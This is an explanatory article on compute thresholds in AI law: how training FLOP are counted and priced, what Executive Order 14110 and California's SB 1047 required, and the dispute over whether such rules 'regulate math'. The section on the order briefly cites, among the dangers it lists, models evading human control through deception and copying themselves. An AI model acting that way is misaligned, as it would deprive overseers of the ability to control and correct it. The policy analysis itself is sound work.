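# Compute thresholds and the charge that AI rules ban mathematics

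## Training compute and how it is counted

Compute is the number of calculations that computers perform to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Compute thresholds place legal duties, such as notifying a government or testing for dangerous abilities, on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Since 2023, several governments have used these thresholds to identify the most powerful models. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25.

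Opponents replied that governments were "regulating math", or even banning matrix multiplication. The slogan has some basis in fact, since nearly all the computation used to build a modern AI model is multiplication and addition. The strength of the objection depends on what those operations are and how much computation 10^26 of them amounts to.

### What a computer does during training

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Most of a language model's parameters are in tables called matrices. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The computer multiplies these lists by one matrix after another, with some simple steps in between, to predict the next token.

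At the start of training, the parameters are random and the predictions are worthless. The computer runs some text through the network (the forward pass) and measures how far each prediction was from the token that actually came next. It then works back through the network to find which way a small change to each parameter would reduce the error (the backward pass), and shifts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this cycle with more text until the model has processed trillions of tokens.

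Multiplying two tables of numbers uses school arithmetic. Each cell of the result is the sum of the products of the numbers in a row of the first table and the matching numbers in a column of the second. For two-by-two tables, each of the four cells takes two multiplications and one addition, so the whole product takes 12 operations. Each is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation.

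Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions for each of the n^2 cells in the result. The exact count is n^2 × (2n − 1), which engineers round to 2n^3 when n is large. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 tables takes about two trillion (2 × 10^12) operations. Doubling n multiplies the number of operations by about eight.

Matrix products dominate training compute for two reasons. First, a large product takes thousands of operations for every number, while the simple steps between products use each number only once or a few times. Second, fetching numbers from memory is slow, and a chip wastes its speed while it waits for data. The 10,000-by-10,000 product needs 2 × 10^8 numbers from memory but then keeps the chip busy for 10,000 operations per number. The chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in *How To Scale Your Model*, a 2025 online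 textbook by engineers at Google DeepMind, gives this as a large part of the reason designers favour architectures built on matrix products. Another chapter, *All About Rooflines*, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

From one product to a whole model is a short step. In the forward pass the computer uses each parameter once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs two further products of the same size, one to find how the error depends on the parameters and one to hand the error on to the layer before. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

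training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text. The result is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the American threshold of 10^26. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would reach that threshold.

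The formula is rough. It leaves out part of attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. Attention also consists mostly of matrix products, and in a large model it takes more computation than everything else once the training passages are longer than about 64,000 tokens. The formula overestimates the compute for "mixture of experts" models, in which only some of the parameters process each token, unless the developer leaves out the idle ones.

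### A total and a speed

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations required to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). They warn against confusing it with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). In their example, Nvidia's A100 AI chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, which adds up to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over a week. Running the chip for longer increases the total without changing its speed.

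The usual spelling is easy to misread. Some writers use "FLOPs" as a plural and "FLOPS" for a speed, and others use one spelling for both. *VRAM Estimation*, an undated set of engineering notes, lists chip speeds in "TFLOPS" and then counts the operations in a matrix product in "FLOPS". Heim and Koessler recommend "FLOP", without an s, for the number of operations.

### How much 10^26 operations is

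Take one chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousand trillion operations every second.

1. 10^26 operations ÷ 10^15 operations per second = 10^11 seconds.
2. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the chip would need about 3,200 years.
3. 10^11 seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 28 million hours of chip time.
4. At a rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the bill is about $70 million.

Developers shorten the 3,200 years by running many chips in parallel. A hundred thousand such chips would finish in just under 12 days, and the rent would still be $70 million.

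Both the speed and the price in this calculation are round numbers, and the speed is somewhat high for the most common chip, Nvidia's H100. The H100, on the market since 2022, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in AI work. It usually reaches only 80 to 85% of that peak, according to *How To Scale Your Model*, and the European Commission assumes 50% in its examples. Nvidia's newer B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, according to *VRAM Estimation*, so it can sustain 10^15 at less than half its peak.

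The price of $2.50 fits the spring of 2026 better than the end of the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, lists one-year contracts for the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), at $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April. Rents then rose. 정 (2026), in iNews24's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports early-September figures from the trading platform Ornn of $3.28 for the H100, up 22% in a month, and $6.75 for the B200 GPU. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October renters were paying $2.74 for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported at the end of November that rents rose over the year as a whole.

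The table repeats the sum with these figures.

| Chip and assumption | Sustained speed (FLOP/s) | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Rent per hour | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 1.0 × 10^15 | 28 million | $2.50 | $70 million |
| H100 at 80% of peak | 7.9 × 10^14 | 35 million | $2.74 | $96 million |
| H100 at 50% of peak | 4.9 × 10^14 | 56 million | $2.74 | $154 million |
| B200 at 50% of peak | 1.1 × 10^15 | 25 million | $6.75 | $167 million |

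$70 million is a low estimate for late 2026, and $95 million to $170 million is more realistic for a developer who rents at market rates. The largest developers own many of their chips or rent them on long contracts, and may pay less. None of these sums includes staff, data or failed experiments.

### The Associated Press error

In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited the governor's decision, the Associated Press misstated the unit of the compute threshold. Its report, which ABC News ran as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the threshold as 10^26 "floating-point operations per second", or 100 septillion calculations "each second". The report made the same mistake about the European threshold. Lawmakers had set a total number of operations, not a rate.

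The Biden order also set a speed threshold, 10^20 FLOP/s, in a separate reporting rule for computing clusters, which are large groups of linked chips. The speed in the Associated Press report is a million times higher. A developer would need 100 billion chips running at 10^15 FLOP/s each to reach it, so a rule with that threshold would have applied to nobody. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, as in the example above.

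A second number in the report is far too low. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, compared training to adding or multiplying numbers on a calculator "ten trillion times or a hundred trillion times". The threshold is a trillion times larger than a hundred trillion operations, which an H100 at its peak does in a tenth of a second. Readers of the report could therefore think that the rule was far too lax to matter, or that a single chip would exceed the threshold almost instantly.

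### What goes into the count

A developer can also calculate training compute from hardware use. The European Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that peak they achieved. For a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time at 50% of peak, this gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%, and it counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Because chips work faster on less precise numbers, the same count can take much less time and money at lower precision.

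Deciding which operations belong to "training" is harder than counting them. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then adjust it with smaller amounts of chosen data (fine-tuning). Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. Customers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so keeping a running total would be impractical.

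That advice was soon out of date. A year later, Heim co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) for the European Commission's research service. It recommends counting by default all computation that directly changes the parameters of the finished model. Developers had begun to get large gains from later stages of training, including training on text generated by other models, and the boundary between stages had become less clear. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably have made a different recommendation a year earlier.

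The Commission now counts compute broadly. If a developer generates 100 artificial training samples, keeps the best ten and does not publish the data, the compute used to make all 100 counts. The Commission does not count safety tests or exploratory experiments that only gave the engineers information. When a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the parent does not count toward the smaller model's total. This last exclusion leaves a gap, since a small model can gain much of a large one's ability while its own count stays low.

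These counting differences don't change the result for a model far from the threshold. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth. The count leaves out algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each operation, which rises as methods improve.

### Thresholds and caps

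A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties begin. A developer who crosses it may keep training, but must report, test or meet the rule's other requirements. A compute cap is an amount above which the law forbids training, either altogether or without permission. If the threshold is 10^26, a company planning a larger run has to tell the government about it, whereas a cap at the same number would require the company to cancel the run or get a licence first. The Biden order, SB 1047 and the EU AI Act all set thresholds.

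Both sides of the dispute accept that AI models run on arithmetic, but they disagree about whether that is a reason not to regulate them. Aguirre, who supports the rules, told the Associated Press that AI models are mostly "multiplying big tables of numbers together". Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist who opposes the rules, objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do".

Critics such as Horowitz argue that a law triggered by an amount of calculation regulates mathematics, whatever its stated purpose. Defenders of thresholds reply that the number is only a filter, used to exempt most developers from any duty and select a few models for closer examination. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, defended the bill's threshold this way. Others think reporting and testing are too little for the most powerful systems and want a legal limit on how much compute anyone may use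 to train a model, which is what the critics fear.

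## What the Biden order and California's SB 1047 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages in the *Federal Register* instructed federal agencies on subjects such as privacy, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. The compute thresholds are in section 4.2, which takes up about two pages.

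Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on AI developers. The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

### The order's reporting duties

Subsection (a) began with companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or had shown an intent to. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. Adding safeguards to the finished product did not take a model out of the definition. These companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

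- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it against attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (another name for its parameters), and how the company protected them;
- the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke failures or dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on a few named dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and models that copy themselves. The clause set no score that a model had to reach and gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model that did badly.

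Subsection (a) also required individuals and other organisations, not only companies, to report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and computing power.

Subsection (b) told the department to define the technical conditions that would trigger these reports and to update them regularly. It also set defaults for the meantime. Reports were due on:

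- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Counting integer operations kept developers from leaving part of the arithmetic out of the total by doing it in whole numbers. The order defined an integer or floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving numbers of that type, so critics were right that it counted mathematics.

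The biological trigger, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times lower than the general one and was the only training threshold within a small organisation's reach. At the round figures used earlier, that much training takes about 28,000 chip-hours and costs about $70,000. A university laboratory could do it on 64 chips in 18 days. The trigger applied to "any model", so the order left unclear whether such a model also had to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which called for tens of billions of parameters.

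The cluster reporting threshold was far out of reach for small operators. Reaching it took about 100,000 H100 chips in one data centre, or about 44,000 of the newer B200s. Owners had to report a cluster of that size even if no one used it to train a large model.

Subsections (c) and (d) concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. They relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad. The Commerce Department was to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. By default this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 mark. The report had to at least identify the customer and disclose the training run.

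Many foreign customers rent American computing power from a reseller in another country. To cover them, the order told the department to require that American providers "prohibit any foreign reseller" from supplying their services unless the reseller reported each such training run. The word "prohibit" appears nowhere else in section 4.2, and this rule still allowed any training run that the reseller reported.

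Under subsection (d), foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of every foreign person who opened an account and keep records of names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. These checks had no compute threshold, so they would have applied even to a customer who rented one chip for an afternoon. The department could exempt resellers or types of account that followed good security practice.

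### The survey, the proposed rule and the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. It then set out a permanent system in a proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

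Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same requirement would apply to clusters above 10^20 operations per second, though the proposal raised the network speed in the definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying the bureau. The bureau would treat the answers as confidential business information. It moved biological models to a separate survey.

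The proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which matches the formula of six operations per parameter per token. Counting the pair as one would have halved the total. The proposal defined training as any process in which a model uses computing power to learn from data, including fine-tuning.

The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies. That range is oddly wide given that the bureau had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, but it fits the proposal's remark that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The bureau estimated the total work for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The bureau expected the number of companies to grow, and noted that the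 department could slow the growth by updating the thresholds.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The department had not issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began, and in practice companies' main obligation under section 4.2 had been to answer the survey. The revocation withdrew the president's instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, which had given the government the power to demand them.

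### Which models SB 1047 covered

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate on 7 February 2024. Lawmakers amended it ten times before sending it to the governor, according to the version list in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so developers never had to comply with it.

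The duties fell on developers of "covered models", a term whose definition changed more than almost anything else in the bill. The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on standard benchmark tests.

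This second test mattered because developers need fewer operations to match an older model as algorithms become more efficient. The California Legislature's text of 8 April (2024) made the effect plainer. It dropped "in 2024" from the operation count and moved it to the performance test, which then compared new models with one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. That standard would have stayed fixed while the number of operations needed to meet it fell, so the bill would have covered ever smaller training runs.

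Lawmakers removed the performance test in June. The California Legislature's text of 5 June (2024) required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. According to the Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the cost test was included because computing gets cheaper, so smaller companies would eventually have crossed the operation count without it.

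The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept both conditions. The developer had to reasonably estimate the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2027 a state agency could raise or lower the number of operations, but it could not change the $100 million, which was adjusted only for inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed out in its June analysis of the bill that if a dangerous model one day cost less than $100 million in compute, only a new law could cover it.

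Lawmakers also had to address fine-tuning, since companies often adapt models trained by others. The February text of SB 1047 counted any modified copy of a model as a "derivative", however much work had gone into it, and left most duties with the original developer. The June text drew a line at 25% of the original training compute. The final bill used fixed amounts instead. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties.

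The Assembly committee doubted that the bill's fine-tuning threshold could work. OpenAI had told its customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A leaked figure for the original training of GPT-4 was 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Under the threshold, the original developer would have had to answer for the effects of further training by others, even when it amounted to nearly a third of the original training. The committee's remedy was to let the agency revise the threshold as evidence came in.

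### What a covered developer had to do

The table compares the bill's main provisions as Wiener introduced it and as the legislature passed it.

| Provision | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute |
| Certificate before training | Required if the developer judged the model safe, under penalty of perjury | None |
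| Safety plan | Copy to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division | Public copy with secrets removed; full copy to the Attorney General on request |
| Shutdown | All copies in a person's custody or control | Training, and all copies that the developer controls |
| Audits | By outsiders "as appropriate" | By an independent auditor every year from 2026 |
| Safety incidents | Report to the Division within 72 hours | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours |
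| Largest civil penalty | 10% of development cost without labour, then 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations |

Both versions targeted "critical harms". In the final text these were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; and other comparably grave harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

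SB 1047 mainly required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" before training began and then follow it. Developers designed their own protocols, which had to describe the tests for critical harm, how those tests accounted for later changes to the model by other people, and the conditions for shutting the model down. The February text also required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included the industry's own best practices, so it would have made voluntary advice legally binding. The August text asked developers only to consider such guidance. It held them to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, judged partly by how their protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

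Before releasing the model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. A senior executive had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release and another every year after that.

The shutdown clause alarmed people who publish "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, because a publisher cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. Lawmakers narrowed the clause for derivatives in June, but Brookings notes that the new wording still applied to "a covered model" without saying who controlled it. The August text limited the clause to models the developer controlled, so open models could stay online without a remote off switch.

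When a cloud customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster had to identify the customer, ask what the computing power was for, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources. Operators could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for a later one.

The Attorney General's power to act before harm occurred is less clear. Brookings says the final amendments, which the AI company Anthropic had requested, allowed a suit only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The text sets a similar condition on the penalties based on compute cost, but it lists court orders separately, without such a condition. A judge might therefore have let the state seek an order against a careless developer earlier than Brookings supposed. The February bill had allowed a court to order the deletion of a model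 and its weights after harm or an imminent threat. The final text mentions only "injunctive or declaratory relief", meaning court orders and rulings in general.

### The certificate before training

The February bill's most disputed provision required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination".

1. The developer asked whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one.
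2. It could answer yes if the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model outside the bill that plainly lacked such capabilities, or than a model that already had a positive determination.
3. If the answer was yes, it sent the Frontier Model Division a certificate with its reasons, under penalty of perjury. The safety plan and most other duties then fell away.
4. If the answer was no, it could still train the model, but only with the full set of protections, and it had to hold off for as long as an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training it tested the model and could make the determination then.

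The California Chamber of Commerce objected in its newsletter (CalChamber, 2024) to the perjury clause and to the certainty that the determination required. In a later passage that the Assembly committee quoted, the chamber argued that a developer cannot know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it, but the bill did not allow training until the developer knew. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that stopped companies from training frontier models altogether.

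The first half of the argument is strong. Predicting a model's abilities from benchmarks before the model exists is hard, and hardest for a model more capable than any before it. The second half misreads the bill, because a developer who could not certify was denied only the exemption and could still train under the fourth step.

Lawmakers conceded in stages. The April text excused a developer who made an honest mistake, reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. By early June they had also made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The amendments of 5 June then lowered the standard to "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than practical certainty. Later that month the Assembly committee abolished the exemption. In its analysis, the committee agreed that asking for a judgement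 on an unbuilt model was confusing. It also argued that if models above the threshold were risky enough to regulate, exempting some of them made little sense. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety plan and assess the risks, but nobody would have to certify anything before training.

The threat of perjury lasted longer. By June it also applied to the yearly certificate of compliance, and critics were claiming that programmers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings traces that claim to the start-up investor Y Combinator, among others, and replies that under California law, perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false. Wiener likewise said, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." The clause therefore created a criminal risk for developers who lied, but not for those whose predictions turned out wrong. The final amendments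 removed the clause, so a false statement of compliance would have brought only the civil liability that California already imposes for lying in documents submitted to the government.

### Four developers

The table shows how the rules apply to four cases. At the round figures used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. The spending in the first two cases is assumed.

| Developer | Operations | Biden order | SB 1047, February | SB 1047, August |
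|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who spends $1,000 | 1.4 × 10^21 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Startup that spends $1 million fine-tuning an open model | 1.4 × 10^24 | Nothing | Terms set by the original developer | Nothing |
| $50 million training run | 7 × 10^25 | Nothing, unless compute is cheaper | Possibly all duties | Nothing |
| $200 million training run | 2.9 × 10^26 | Reports | All duties | All duties |

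The student is about 70,000 times below the threshold. Two provisions in the order might still have affected a student. A student who trained a model on DNA sequences with a laboratory's $70,000 budget could have crossed the biological threshold and would then have had to report. A student who lived abroad and rented chips from a foreign reseller would have had to prove their identity, whatever they used the chips for.

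The startup's position depends on the model it starts from. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 operations in the bill's threshold, so adapting an open model of the time would not have made the startup subject to the bill. If the startup adapted a later model that was covered, the final bill would have made it responsible only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and its $1 million budget is far too small for either. The February bill would have required the original developer to impose "reasonable requirements" on anyone who built on its model, so the startup would probably have faced those requirements as licence terms.

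The order was vaguer about fine-tuning. It applied to "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but did not specify whether a company that slightly altered such a model became its developer. Under the proposed rule, the startup would not have had this duty, because the duty applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations and the startup's own run is far smaller.

The final text of SB 1047 left a small gap, because it counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of a covered model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a cheaper fine-tuned copy as neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, although cheap fine-tuning was what had worried the Assembly committee. The original developer would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning in its tests.

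The three texts differ most on the $50 million run. Under the August bill its developer had no duties, however many operations the money bought. Under the order only operations mattered, so the developer would have to report if chips fell below about $1.80 an hour, because $50 million would then buy more than 10^26 operations. Under the February bill the test was performance, so a developer who used better methods than those of 2024 to match a 10^26-operation model with 7 × 10^25 operations would have had to certify the model's safety or take on the whole list of protections.

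The $200 million run passes 10^26 operations at every chip speed and rent in the earlier table, so all three texts apply. The order required its developer to tell the Commerce Department about the planned run, the security of the weights and the results of its red-team tests, and the proposed rule would have required it to report again each quarter. The developer also had to report its cluster if it owned one that was large enough. The August bill would have required it to write and publish a safety plan before training, test the model before release, sign a statement of compliance, pay for an audit each year and report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have cost it up to $20 million, and a later one up to $60 million. The February bill would also have required it to decide before training whether it could certify the model as safe.

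### What was forbidden

Neither the order nor any of these versions of SB 1047 capped the compute a developer could use. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold", and the text supports this. The bill's prohibitions depended on risk.

The closest thing to a ban in the final version of SB 1047 was section 22603(c). It said a developer "shall not" make a covered model available to the public or to customers "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". It also barred the developer from using such a model itself, except to train it, to evaluate it reasonably or to comply with the law. A company could therefore finish training such a model and keep studying it, but could not sell it, publish it or use it in its own business.

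Until June, this clause required developers to "refrain from" releasing such a model. The Assembly committee consulted a dictionary definition of "refrain," concluded that the wording arguably required developers only to try their best, and replaced it with an outright prohibition.

The February version of SB 1047 required a developer without a safety determination to "refrain from initiating training" while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed this requirement in its analysis of the March version, and it was still in the bill on 5 June. The committee's June amendments removed it. Until then, opponents were right that SB 1047 could stop a company from training a model, although the restriction depended on a judgement about danger, and the operation count only determined which developers had to make that judgement.

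The final August text of SB 1047 kept a weaker restraint, referring to the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have held a company liable for training recklessly, but the company would not have needed permission to train a model, even one using 10^28 operations, a hundred times the threshold. The Biden order did not require permission either.

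## The case that compute rules regulate mathematics

Neither the Biden order nor SB 1047 capped compute outright, so opponents who accused them of regulating mathematics relied on four independent claims. They argued that a limit on operations is a limit on arithmetic, that law should govern how people use a technology rather than the technology itself, that a count of operations gives no indication of danger, and that code and calculation are forms of expression protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

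### Training is arithmetic

The premise of the first claim, that AI is math, is true. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), called AI "math and code" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* in mid-2023. He said it involves "lots of matrix multiplication", which anyone can learn from a textbook. He was arguing against fear of AI, because he thought a machine built from such parts lacks the drive to conquer that evolution gave living things.

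Opponents of compute rules argue that if a training run consists of additions and multiplications, a law that starts to apply above a certain amount of training applies because somebody did a lot of arithmetic. The count also ignores content, since a model trained on sonnets and a model trained on weapon designs use the same arithmetic. On this reading, Horowitz's complaint about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" is a literal description. Martin Casado, another partner at Horowitz's firm, added a historical argument. His *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) listed "attempting to regulate math" beside backdoors in phones and encryption, among policies that he said had failed whenever governments tried them.

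The last step of the inference is wrong. Any activity can be described in terms of its smallest parts, and a rule about the amount of the activity can then be described as a rule about those parts. A speed limit restricts motion, but physicists can still study motion. A rule that makes farmers register large stocks of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, restricts a quantity of molecules but does not restrict chemistry. Similarly, under both AI texts anyone could still multiply any two matrices, prove a theorem about them or publish a faster way to multiply them. The training threshold applied only to calculations that train a model, so a physicist who used 10^26 operations to simulate a star would not have had to report the simulation, although the owner of the computers might have had to report the cluster.

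These comparisons fail in two ways. First, a car's speed and the size of a fertiliser stock are close measures of the danger, because the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed and a fertiliser stock can explode where it sits. A compute threshold is a less direct measure, because any danger comes from what the finished model can do, not from the 10^26 multiplications themselves. Second, calculation is a way of finding things out, which driving and storing fertiliser mostly are not, so a burden on calculation can be a burden on inquiry.

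Describing an activity by its parts can also make a rule look more innocent than it is. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that singled out the press. Smaller users were exempt, so a few large newspapers paid most of the tax. The parts therefore don't settle the matter either way, and one has to look at what the rule does to the whole activity and whether that activity deserves special protection.

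### Uses and the technology

A more general objection is that governments should leave technologies alone and regulate what people do with them. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), Andreessen advised against regulating AI "any more than you regulated microchips", operating systems or databases. He argued that existing law already covers most uses. A company that designs a drug with AI needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), like any other drug company.

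Steven Sinofsky, who led products at Microsoft for many years, made the fullest version of this objection in November 2023, days after Biden signed the order. In *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published in Hardcore Software, he asked readers to imagine the same caution when modern computing began. Officials who feared that calculators would outdo the best human mathematicians might have capped the clock speed of microprocessors or the largest number a chip could compute. Fear of an all-knowing network might have led them to limit the speed of data packets and the number of connected computers. In his database example, IBM helps write the rules and may build what it likes, while everyone else must stay below a certain size or accept obligations that no small company can afford.

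Sinofsky objected to the order's timing. In his account, the government of the 1970s regulated problems it knew about and paid for inventions, whereas the order regulated problems that nobody had yet seen. He thought that AI in 2023 was about as mature as the personal computer in 1990, when a law requiring bug-free software would have been absurd because no one knew how to write it. In the podcast episode *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he still argued that governments were acting before they understood the technology.

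Most of his imagined rules are caps, and the order contained none. A closer parallel would require makers of the very fastest processors to tell the government each processor's speed and what tests they had run. His database example fits better because it sets a size threshold and imposes duties above it. That example works as a warning because its duties are crushing, so its force depends on how burdensome the order's duties were.

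The historical claim is also weaker than it sounds. The United States did regulate computers by speed, through export controls, and it now restricts exports of AI chips. Neither Andreessen nor Casado rejects such controls outright. Andreessen told Stratechery that keeping advanced chips from China was "fair enough", if it could work, and he took the same view of keeping plutonium from hostile regimes. Casado wrote that limits on chip exports had had "limited but likely positive outcomes". Someone can consistently support restrictions on foreign rivals and oppose them at home, but can't then object that governments never regulate the technology itself.

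Andreessen's drug example also works against him. The FDA requires evidence of safety and its own approval before a medicine is sold, rather than waiting to punish the seller after it hurts people. That is far more than the order asked of AI developers. Punishing misuse afterwards works well when the harm is limited and the culprit can be taken to court, but it works badly for a pandemic, which is why governments control pathogens and plutonium before anyone has misused them.

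The dispute comes down to whether a powerful model is more like a database or more like plutonium. Casado proposed that lawmakers depart from existing policy only where AI creates "marginal risk", meaning a new class of risk that older computer systems did not pose. He cited the internet worm as a past example. He thought AI had not met this test, and pointed to GPT-2, an OpenAI model that many had called too dangerous to release, and to the deepfakes that did not swing the 2024 election. The test is sensible, but its result changes as models do, and his evidence dates from December 2024. It also creates a difficulty for his side, because a government can't learn whether the newest models pose a new class of risk unless somebody tests them and passes on the results, which was most of what the order required.

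### A ban and a burden

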